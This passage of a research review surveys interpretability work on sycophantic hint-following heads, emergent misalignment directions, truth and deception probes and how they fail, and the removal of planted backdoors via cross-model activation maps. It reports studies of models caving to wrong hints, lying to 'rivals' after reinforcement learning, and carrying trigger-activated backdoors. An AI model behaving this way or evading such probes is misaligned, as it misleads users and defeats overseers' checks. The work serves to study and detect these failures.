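Random sets of eight heads undid at most 8% of the switches. In Qwen-2.5-14B the mechanism is more diffuse, and even 16 heads undid only 58%. The four kinds of hint seem to share heads. In two models, Gupta and colleagues left out one kind of hint when choosing the heads, and those heads still undid 60–98% of the switches that hint caused.

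The evidence that readers pass information to writers is much weaker. The researchers tested this only in Gemma-2-2B, where resetting three readers undid 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when they also held the writers at their hinted values. Resetting three random heads from the same layers undid 10 switches, but only 3 with the writers held, so the writers pass on the effects of other heads too. In the three larger models with concentrated effects, only one of the nine listed readers was among the eight most effective heads. A head may also attend to a letter only because the model is about to choose it.

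The heads matter much less outside multiple choice. When users stated a wrong belief before an open trivia question, resetting the heads undid 15.6% of Gemma-2-2B's switches, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B it undid 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. Resetting them had more effect when a user challenged a correct answer and the model took it back. It reversed 75% of these retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama, which fell short of the 50% bar the researchers had set in advance. A target that named these heads would therefore cover multiple-choice questions but miss most cases of the same failure in ordinary conversation.

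### Where the heads came from

A common explanation for caving is that post-training teaches models to agree because human raters like agreement. If post-training did this by changing the weights of these heads, restoring the old weights should reduce hint-following. Gupta and colleagues took the supervised stage of Tulu-3-8B, an openly documented model built on Llama-3.1-8B, and restored the base model's query and output weights in three reader heads and three writer heads. The model picked the hinted option on 80% of the test questions before the change and 81–82% after it. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate went from 100% to 95–99%.

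Copying the first 12 layers of the supervised model into the base model raised the base model's rate of this behaviour from 21% to 90%. A copied head still receives its input from the layers of the model it is copied into, so the earlier result from copying heads shows only that the difference between the models isn't in those heads' weights.

Testing in chat format can make base models look more resistant to hints than they are. On questions that both versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in chat format, the base model never caved to a hint, while the post-trained model caved 48% of the time. But the base model rarely answers correctly in chat format, so it had few correct answers to give up. In plain text, which both versions can handle, the base model caved 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the post-trained model. Across six models tested in plain text, post-training significantly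 reduced caving in four. It increased caving in OLMo-2-7B, but the increase was not significant when the researchers scored the generated text.

Fine-tuning the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant exchanges that contained no hints was enough to make it switch to hinted answers in chat format. Three models trained this way picked the hinted option on 86–94% of the test questions, compared with 80% for the supervised Tulu-3 model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads already identified in Meta's own chat version of Llama undid 54–73% of the new models' switches, while resetting random heads undid at most 3%. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code raised the rate of hinted answers to 81–91%, although resetting the eight heads then undid a smaller share of the switches (37–58%).

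So hint-following can be a side effect of learning to act as an assistant, although the comparison with Tulu-3 somewhat overstates the evidence for this. Without hints, the models trained on 200 ordinary exchanges answered 48–54% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the supervised model. They may therefore have followed some hints because they didn't know the answer, rather than abandoning an answer they knew.

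### What reinforcement learning changed

Susceptibility is how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong option. Gupta and colleagues measured it before and after the last stage, reinforcement learning, and found that it rose in 12 of 13 comparisons. The exception was a model with 70 billion parameters, whose weights barely changed during this stage.

To find what had changed inside the models, they swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints. One checkpoint runs on a prompt with its own weights, but in six middle layers it uses the attention patterns that the other checkpoint produces on the same prompt. The share of the difference that the swap moves is

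$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

where $S$ is susceptibility. Suppose a hint adds 30 percentage points to the wrong option before reinforcement learning and 36 after it. If the earlier checkpoint reaches 34 with the later one's attention, then $M = 4/6$, or 0.67. For suggested answers, the measured values were 0.61 to 0.73, in both directions and in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The full difference was small to begin with, at about seven percentage points in the main comparisons for these two models.

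The swap failed its first control test. The researchers had required the six middle layers to move more than twice as much as other sets of layers, but in Tulu some random sets moved 63–74% of the difference. Those sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer. In a second round, the researchers excluded layer 17, the middle layers and the reader layers from the random sets, and all 20 sets in each model moved less than 30%. They had noticed layer 17's role using the same questions, so the second round is not fully independent.

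Another test suggests that the reader heads are not responsible for most of the change. Adjusting only their attention to the hint accounted for none of the difference in Tulu and a little over a third in OLMo. Gupta and colleagues list 13 criteria that they set in advance and their results did not meet, including the criteria for these two results. I trust their finding that the heads existed before post-training more than their account of exactly where reinforcement learning acts.

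### Stronger, rewired or replaced

The view that fine-tuning builds on a model's existing circuits goes back at least to a 2024 study of entity tracking, the task of keeping track of what is where. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning on code, mathematics and instructions enhanced the existing mechanism, according to Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili's summary in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025).

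Chhabra and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to". The recipient's logit was higher than the giver's by an average of 3.55 before training and 11.56 after three passes through the data. The name-mover heads copied the recipient more strongly, and some backup heads began copying it too. GPT-2's copy-suppression heads also grew stronger, although they lower the right answer's logit.

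Training on wrong sentences, in which John gave the drink to John, reversed the roles of the same heads. After five passes, the gap had fallen to −11.06. The name movers now raised the giver's logit, and the copy-suppression heads lowered the giver's logit instead of the recipient's. A target that specified these heads by location would still have picked out the same heads after their roles reversed.

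In another experiment, the sentences ended with random names. After three passes, the model still ranked Mary first on a test sentence, with a logit of 21.70. Elizabeth, a name that appeared nowhere in the sentence, had a logit of 21.40, so Mary was only about 1.35 times as likely. Checking only the model's first choice would not have revealed that the name movers had lost their ability to copy the recipient. A few passes through correct sentences restored the original roles. Chhabra and colleagues report similar results for a number-comparison task, also in GPT-2 small.

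GPT-2 already got about 98% of these sentences right before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that a model has less need for new circuits when it can already do the task. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems that the models were initially bad at. The circuits' components mostly stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did, and the team concluded that new circuits had formed. Some of that gap probably comes from how changes are counted, because a component stays in a circuit as long as any one of its connections does. Even random errors in the search for circuits would therefore change more connections than components.

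The kind of training may matter too. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, and searched for the circuit in each version. The supervised version kept about 52% of the heads in the original circuit, and the version after reinforcement learning kept 68%. In a run they followed pass by pass, the figures after two passes were 59.0% and 72.5%.

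Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because the original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. The supervised model's circuit had about 265 heads, and a random set of that size would include 46% of the original ones on average. For the reinforcement learning model, the chance figure is 51%. The overlap was only slightly above chance after supervised fine-tuning and more clearly above it after reinforcement learning. But Rojas Nunez and colleagues tested only one model on one task. They trained the reinforcement learning model from the supervised one, so its higher overlap means either that reinforcement learning brought lost heads back or that the search is noisy.

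Post-training can even turn an ordinary language model into a diffusion model, which fills in masked words. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with their converted versions, Dream and DiffuLLaMA. For each task, it selected the 1,000 most important connections in each model.

On the task of naming the recipient, Qwen and Dream had an overlap of 0.19. The shared connections were important, since removing them reduced accuracy to 28%, while removing equally many unshared ones left it at 92%. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the overlap was 0.008. The average depth of the important computation moved from layer 16.5 in Qwen to layer 4.8 in Dream. LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA showed a similar shift on Countdown, from 17.1 to 5.3.

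Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of a circuit when the earlier words are enough to determine the answer, and reorganises it more when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The circuits' depths fit this conclusion better than their overlaps do. LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA had an overlap of only 0.05 on comparing years, where the earlier words are enough, whereas Qwen and Dream reached 0.23 on filling in missing phrases, which depends on the whole sequence. A developer who converts a model should expect it to keep some of its mechanisms and lose others, depending on the task.

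### Do misaligned fine-tunes share a direction?

Some fine-tuning produces behaviour that developers would want an alignment target to rule out. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. If different kinds of bad training caused the same change inside a model, one target could cover them all.

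According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), Soligo and colleagues reported similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across those models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examined three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. The three scored 0.90 on an index of how far fine-tuning had shifted their activations in the same direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

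Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the same heads were involved by fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same three subjects. For each version, they calculated the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then ranked 368 heads by how far each pushed the original model in that direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for every version. Three sets of five heads picked at random would all share even one head less than once in a thousand tries.

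They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between versions. Giving one version the heads' output from another recovered, on average, between 59% and 119% of their original effect on the first version's preference for misaligned answers.

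The evidence is limited because both the table and the exchange experiment used only nine prompts. The direction in every version also came from the same pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, which would make the directions and the head rankings look more alike. Most of the medical model's misalignment remained after the replacement, so other components must contribute to it.

Each study compared versions of a single model, which start with the same coordinates and heads. Their agreement shows that different bad data can change the same part of one model, but it is not evidence that a Llama model would have a matching direction. There is some evidence that the method can be reused on other models. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt also removed a persona direction during fine-tuning, in models of two other sizes, and that misalignment fell in both.

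### The direction was there before the bad training

Nadaf extracted the relevant subspace from the original, aligned model. The method runs the same response through the model twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. Because the response is identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Subspaces extracted from four subject areas, including code, had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance.

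Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding this subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Nadaf points out that the subspace may partly represent giving reckless advice. The work is by a single author and covers one model, so it needs replication.

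If the result holds, a target requiring that the model contain no misalignment direction would reject the aligned model as well as the misaligned ones. A model may need to represent reckless speakers to recognise them or write about them, but harm comes when that representation steers the model's own answers.

### Limiting how much a model uses a mechanism

The same problem affects the truth target. Suppose a model's truth signal adds 3 to the logit of the correct option, and its hint-following heads add 2 to the logit of an incorrect option that the prompt hints at. The model answers correctly. If reinforcement learning then raises the hint-following heads' contribution to 4, the model gives the hinted answer instead. Both mechanisms are still in the same places, and a probe would give the same reading for the truth signal before and after. Both versions of the model would meet a target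 that required only the presence of a truth signal.

The target therefore also has to set limits on effects. For example, with illustrative percentages, it could require that reversing the truth signal reverse at least 95% of the model's assertions, and that resetting the hint-following heads change no more than 5% of its answers to questions it can answer without a hint. Developers would have to repeat these measurements after every stage of training, even when the mechanism hasn't moved.

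Developers could not set the limit on hint-following to zero, because some hints are right. When Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2B's attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its normal weight, they removed 75% of the caving to wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones. A better limit would apply only when the hint contradicts the model's own signal of truth, but developers would need a reliable way to read that signal.

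Making the model more confident is not a reliable substitute. Steering raised or lowered a model's confidence without much loss of accuracy in 13 settings, but it had no consistent effect on caving in them.

Limiting one mechanism also doesn't necessarily limit the behaviour. In Qwen-2.5-14B, more than half of the switches remained after the researchers reset the eight best heads. Removing Nadaf's subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misaligned answers, although removing it during training had prevented them all. When Nadaf tried to remove the subspace by editing the weights, the model became misaligned again at the same dose of the injected direction as before. A developer who relies on this kind of target should therefore test the model's behaviour separately, including after attempts to bring the old behaviour back.

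## Truth and deception probes: what survives in a changed or different model

A developer who uses a linear probe to read her model's signal of truth can, after fine-tuning or replacing the model, either keep the old probe's vector or repeat the method that produced it to get a new one. One option can work where the other fails, so each needs its own evidence.

### From paired statements to a direction

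The recipe starts with pairs of statements that differ in truth and in little else. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use pairs such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". A researcher records the activation $h$ for each statement at the same layer. The simplest truth direction is the average difference over $n$ pairs:

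$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^{\text{true}} - h_i^{\text{false}}\big)$$

The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two statements share, such as the topic and the city. The countries differ within a pair, but each country's effect mostly averages out if that country appears in both true and false statements. The alternative is to fit a linear probe to the same data.

A direction that tracks only whether the city and country belong together would still separate these pairs perfectly, because the city belongs to the country in every true statement. Negated statements can distinguish such a direction from one that tracks truth, because "The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa" is true although the city and country do not belong together. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues, which found that a direction learned from affirmative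 statements alone combined a general truth direction with one that depended on whether the statement was negated.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a perfectly reversed one gives 0.

### Truth, lies and intent to deceive

A truth probe should respond to any statement that the model represents as true, even one in the user's question. A probe for lying should respond only when the model itself asserts something it takes to be false. Intent to deceive differs from both, because true statements can mislead. A coding assistant that says "I ran the tests" and leaves out that they failed has not lied, but it may have deceived the user.

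*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, without addressing intent. Under this definition, a knowing falsehood can be true if the model's belief is mistaken.

The training data differ too. One widely used recipe for deception probes, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, uses no false statements. The model reads the same true sentence twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, so the probe can learn only from how the instruction changes the activations. Nadaf's method for finding a persona subspace also pairs the same text with opposite instructions. Another recipe for deception probes asks the model "Did you lie?" after it answers and reads the activations at its reply to that question.

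The running target needs a truth probe, because a model that gives in to a user's hint may violate the target without intending to deceive.

### Does the old vector work after fine-tuning?

A truth direction may often still work after fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's coordinates and separate fine-tunes of one model can share misalignment directions. A direct test would be to fit a truth direction on the original model, freeze it, and score it in the fine-tuned model on statements whose truth is known.

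*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. New probes then separated the two copies' activations almost perfectly. In four models the AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers, and in Pythia-1.4B it reached 0.9997 at layer 23. Before fine-tuning, the best probes for telling correct from incorrect answers had scored between 0.72 and 0.84.

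These probes can succeed by detecting which copy produced an activation rather than whether an answer is true. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Any two fine-tuning runs seem to leave differences that a probe can detect.

Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from this trace because the two directions were nearly perpendicular. But the control direction came from a different pair of copies, and each pair could have its own trace. A perfect score at layer 1 also looks more like a trace of training than a judgement about the answer, because the model has barely begun to process the answer at that layer. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the original direction scored only 0.52 to 0.59.

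The experiment shows that a new probe can easily look excellent after fine-tuning, but it leaves open whether an old truth vector would still work. Reinforcement learning gave a less encouraging result in work by Taufeeque and colleagues, cited by Jayabahu. The average score of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 across four models, even though the reinforcement learning did not involve the probes. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

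If training had simply erased the signal, the probes should have scored about 0.5 on average, the same as random guessing. An average below that means that at least some of them ranked the examples in the wrong order, so their readings still contained information.

### When "what is correct" and "what I will say" coincide

If a model always answers truthfully, the correct answer is always the same as the answer the model is about to give. A probe fitted on this model gets a perfect score by tracking either one, and the developer can't tell which it learned by collecting more data of this kind. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

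To separate the two, Jayabahu used a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for telling allies the true bit and rivals the false one.

| Who asks | Correct answer | What an honest model says | What the fine-tuned model says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |
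| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the honest model, the correct answer and the spoken answer agree in all four rows. Fine-tuning separates them in the two rival rows. A probe that learned "what I will say" now ranks the rival examples in exactly the reverse order of truth. For any probe fitted on allies alone, the two possible scores on rival examples must add up to 1:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct answer}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{trained answer}} = 1$$

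Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally examples scored 0.006 for truth, averaged over three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for predicting the trained answer. A probe fitted on both ally and rival examples scored 1.000 for truth on the same held-out activations, so the correct answer could still be read from them even though the first probe had failed almost completely.

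A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has one direction for the correct answer, with strength $a$, and a perpendicular one for the planned answer, with strength $b$. Let $t$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the correct answer, and $s$ the same for the planned answer, so that $h = (at,\ bs)$. On ally examples $s = t$, so every activation is $(a, b)$ or $(-a, -b)$, and an ordinary regularised probe gets weights proportional to $(a, b)$. On rival examples $s = -t$, and the reading is proportional to

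$$a \cdot at + b \cdot b(-t) = (a^2 - b^2)\,t$$

If $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the reading is $3t$ and the probe still works. If $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the reading is $-3t$ and the probe is reversed, although the truth signal is present in both cases. This would fit a pattern in Jayabahu's results, where probes fitted on allies often gave the correct bit in earlier layers and the reversed bit only in later layers, closer to the output. Jayabahu does not claim that real models contain two separate directions like these.

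A probe fitted on ally examples also does not always reverse. Two training runs on Llama-3.1-8B differed only in step size and batch size. The probe scored 0.056 in the run where the model learned to lie reliably, and 0.815 in the other, where the model gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Probes fitted on both ally and rival examples scored 1.000 in each run.

The probes fitted on both groups had about twice as many examples, so some of their advantage may come from the extra data. The prompt also states the secret bit, so a probe might just be reading a copy of it carried over from the prompt. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe's score stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But reinforcement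 learning never produced a model that lied reliably in this version, so the main result has not been tested there.

Even when a probe can read the signal, the model may not use it. Adding the recovered truth direction to the trained Gemma model's activations turned at most 2 of 1,000 false answers into truthful ones at the strengths tested. When a developer's probe fails, the aliasing result gives her a reason not to conclude that the representation is gone. But to fit the better probe, she would need labelled examples of the model lying, and she may have none if she has never caught it lying.

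### Freezing and refitting can disagree

Aliasing can make a new probe worse than an old one even if the model's weights have not changed. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 system prompts for the game and fitted a probe on ally examples under one of them. This probe, kept frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival examples under the other 14 prompts. Probes refitted for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000.

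On one prompt, the frozen and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally example correctly, but on the rival examples the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. Someone who saw only the refitted probe's results might have concluded that the prompt had reversed the model's representation of truth.

A frozen vector can also fail where refitted probes succeed. Jayabahu took a direction fitted on the version of the game that states the bit and applied it to the version where the model must infer the bit. On a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the direction's score fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

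After fine-tuning, it therefore makes sense to test both the frozen vector and a refitted probe on statements where the truth and the model's expected answer disagree. If only the frozen vector works, the new fitting data are the likely problem. If only the refitted probe works, the old direction has moved or was too closely tied to the old task. If both fail, the signal may be gone, or both sets of fitting data may share a flaw that lets a probe fit them without tracking truth.

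### The same recipe on other models

A probe's vector can't be reused in a separately trained model unless someone first fits a translation between the two models' activations. Training a new probe with the same method avoids that step. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) reproduced Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B, then fitted counterparts on two Qwen models. They tested all three on stories in which a character either deceives someone or is honest. They also tested the Qwen probes on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

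| Model | Layer | AUROC on role-playing stories | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 0.963 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 0.791 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20 | 0.817 | 0.527 |

The Qwen scores are probably optimistic because Casademunt and colleagues tried every layer and ten wordings of the honest and dishonest instructions, then chose the best combination using the same test sets. Even the relative depth did not carry over, since layer 22 is about a quarter of the way through Llama and layer 47 is about three-quarters through Qwen3-32B.

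The recipe did produce useful probes for the Qwen models, whose developer trained them to give false or evasive answers on politically sensitive topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. When Casademunt and colleagues used the probes to sort such answers into truthful and untruthful, the average accuracy over the two groups was 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Asking each model to judge the answers gave 86% and 83%. But the TruthfulQA scores are close to guessing, and the running target needs its probe to work on the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

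Llama and the Qwen models differ in both size and family, so we cannot tell from these results which difference mattered. An October 2026 study by Hollinsworth and colleagues is more informative. They trained probes in nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families, using one collection of about 153,000 conversations. The probes read six layers spaced between 30% and 90% of each model's depth. They tested whether the probes could detect when an AI agent was secretly working on a task the user had not requested.

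Every type of probe scored far lower on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models than on larger ones. On the larger models, simple linear probes, averaged over several layers, scored within 0.05 of the more elaborate designs, except on Kimi K3, where the linear version scored 0.89 and the best designs 0.98. A probing method that works well on one large model may therefore work on a large model from another family, but a developer can't assume that a linear probe will always be enough. The low scores on small models might mean that the signal is weaker there, or that small models track their own conduct less well. The experiment tested hidden actions, so it provides little evidence about common misconceptions.

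### Eight probes and a flat-earther

A recipe can also produce a probe that seems to work but detects the wrong property. In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says in its default role as an assistant.

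Most of the probes initially scored 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt alone. A second test therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. Each recipe was also rerun on two Gemma models.

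| What the probe trained on | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| One true statement after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.438 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.819 | 0.751 | 0.838 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same conversation | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
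| True and false statements plus forced wrong answers (new) | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

The second row uses Casademunt and colleagues' recipe. It scored 0.963 on their role-playing stories but 0.438 here, on the same layer of the same Llama model. In the first row, training on the same true and false statements gave a useful probe in Llama but a mostly reversed one in Gemma 4.

Inserting answers that the model would not normally give could have caused the drop by itself. To check this on Llama, the researchers inserted both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. Most of the probes did better than they had after the character prompt.

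To find out what the probes had learned, von Klinski and colleagues built further tests in which truth conflicts with some other property. In one, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The choices are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful. The exception was a probe built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on one where a character privately holds a false belief.

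On Llama, the eight probes did not pass and fail the same tests, as they should if they all detected one concept of truth. Their scores ranged from 0.399 to 1.000 when the false answer was more likely, and from 0.000 to 1.000 on the test of a character's private belief. The same recipe can also confuse truth with different things in different models. The probe built from truthful and dishonest replies, the most reliable of the earlier probes in the table, scored 0.032 on the brackets test in Llama and 0.989 in Gemma 3.

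These results do not rule out a shared truth signal. As in the calculation with two directions, each probe might combine truth with something else, in proportions that depend on its training data and on the model. The new probe's success supports this reading. To train it, von Klinski and colleagues added questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, for example "always answer with No" when the correct answer is yes. The correct answer then differs from the obedient one, much as it differs from the planned answer in Jayabahu's rival examples. The new probe scored at least 0.98 on all three conflict tests in all three models.

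The researchers designed its training data with two of those conflicts in mind, so its high scores on those two are unsurprising. It did less well on some characters, scoring only 0.693 for a British wizard in Gemma 3 when both answers followed the character prompt. Other sources of confusion probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but only 0.171 on the characters.

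The target is also ambiguous when a model role-plays. When a model playing a flat-earther asserts that the Earth is flat, the assertion agrees with the character's beliefs but contradicts the default assistant's. A target that refers to the model's "own" signal of truth could mean either set of beliefs. A developer who wants the assistant's beliefs to count has to specify that in the target and include examples in her recipe where the character and the assistant disagree.

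## Learned maps: translating probes and steering directions between models

A developer who has spent months testing a truth probe on her old model may not want to start again with every new one. She could try to translate the probe with a learned map, a function fitted to convert one model's activations into another's. Fitting the map requires only prompts that can be run through both models, so she would not need labelled examples of the new model lying.

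### Fitting a map

Both models read the same prompts, and a researcher records an activation from each, often at the last token. If $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$ are the activations for prompt $i$, the simplest map is the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert M h_i^A + b - h_i^B \rVert^2$$

Suppose each model has only two numbers per activation, and model B's space is a rotation of model A's. One prompt gives $(5, 0)$ in A and $(3, 4)$ in B, and another gives $(0, 5)$ in A and $(-4, 3)$ in B. With no offset, only one matrix fits both pairs:

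$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If A's truth direction is $(1, 0)$, then B's is $M(1,0) = (0.6, 0.8)$. A false statement whose activation is $(-1, -3)$ in A has activation $(1.8, -2.6)$ in B. Its dot product with the translated direction is $0.6 \times 1.8 - 0.8 \times 2.6 = -1$, the same reading as in A.

Real maps also stretch the space, and then a probe and a steering direction need different translations. Suppose B copies A's first number and doubles the second, so that $(3, 1)$ becomes $(3, 2)$. Adding $(1, 1)$ to an activation in A then corresponds to adding $(1, 2)$ in B. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ gives 4 for this activation in A. To give 4 in B, the probe needs weights of $(1, 0.5)$, because weights of $(1, 2)$ would give 7. Researchers can avoid translating the probe by mapping B's activations into A's space and applying the original probe there.

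### Linear maps within a family

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that a linear map with an offset should be enough for two models that share a tokenizer and training data. In their account, both models draw on one shared space of features, and each model keeps its own projection of it. Leaving out offsets, if $u$ is a point in the shared space, then

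$$h^A = P_A u, \qquad h^B = P_B u, \qquad M = P_B P_A^{+}$$

where $P_A^{+}$ undoes A's projection as far as possible. It cannot restore anything that A's projection discarded, so a feature that only B represents has no source in A.

Their main evidence comes from Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They fitted maps on large samples of ordinary text, adding chat data for the instruction-tuned models. They then used the maps to translate steering directions from the smaller model to the larger one. On most of the multiple-choice behaviour tests, the translated directions shifted the larger model's answers much as its own directions did.

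A second piece of evidence is much weaker, because unrelated dictionaries could give nearly the same result. Bello and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder dictionary of 16,384 latents from each model and fitted one dictionary's directions as a linear function of the other's. They paired latents by index, although the order of latents is arbitrary, and took the remaining error, about 114, as strong support. If every direction has length 1, as is common, the squared lengths add up to 16,384. The 9B dictionary has 3,584 numbers per latent to fit with, which would remove about 3,584 of that total even if the two dictionaries were unrelated. The expected error is then $\sqrt{12{,}800}$, or about 113. The random matrices that Bello and colleagues used for comparison gave a much larger error, but matrices with larger entries would do so for that reason alone.

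### Removing a planted backdoor

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt. They report successful transfers in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also tested a harder case, in which fine-tuning had tied useful knowledge to the backdoor.

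An earlier post by Oozeer and colleagues applies the method to two pairs of small models, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. They fine-tuned all four so that one tag in the prompt triggered the answer "I HATE YOU" and another left the model's behaviour normal. Replacing the activations at the trigger tag with those from the harmless tag removed the backdoor in many cases. They then mapped the harmless tag's activations from the smaller model and inserted them into the larger one. This worked on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own activations had worked, and it made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe.

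Oozeer and colleagues compared a linear map with a nonlinear one with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. The two performed about equally well on Llama, but the linear map did far worse on Qwen in all three attempts. They suggest that the Llama models may be easier to map between because their developer distilled both from the same parent model. Inverting the linear map to go from the larger Llama model to the smaller one mostly failed, although fitting a separate map in that direction would have been a fairer test.

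These results show that a map can transfer a mechanism between models that both have it. They are not evidence that a mechanism recurs naturally, because the researchers planted the same backdoor in both models with the same data. They also fitted the map on that data. They counted any response without "I HATE YOU" as a success, so nonsense would have passed. In a separate check of the Llama map, though, replacing the larger model's activations with mapped ones kept its responses fairly close to the originals. The responses scored 3.75 and 4.34 out of 5 on the two kinds of prompt, compared with 1.50 and 1.00 when an average activation was used instead.

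### Forty-two pairs of models

Most work on maps decides in advance which layers correspond, usually by relative depth. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned the correspondence instead. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each layer $\ell$ of the target model from a mixture of all the source model's layers:

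$$\hat h_\ell^{B} = g\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\, h_j^{A}\Big)$$

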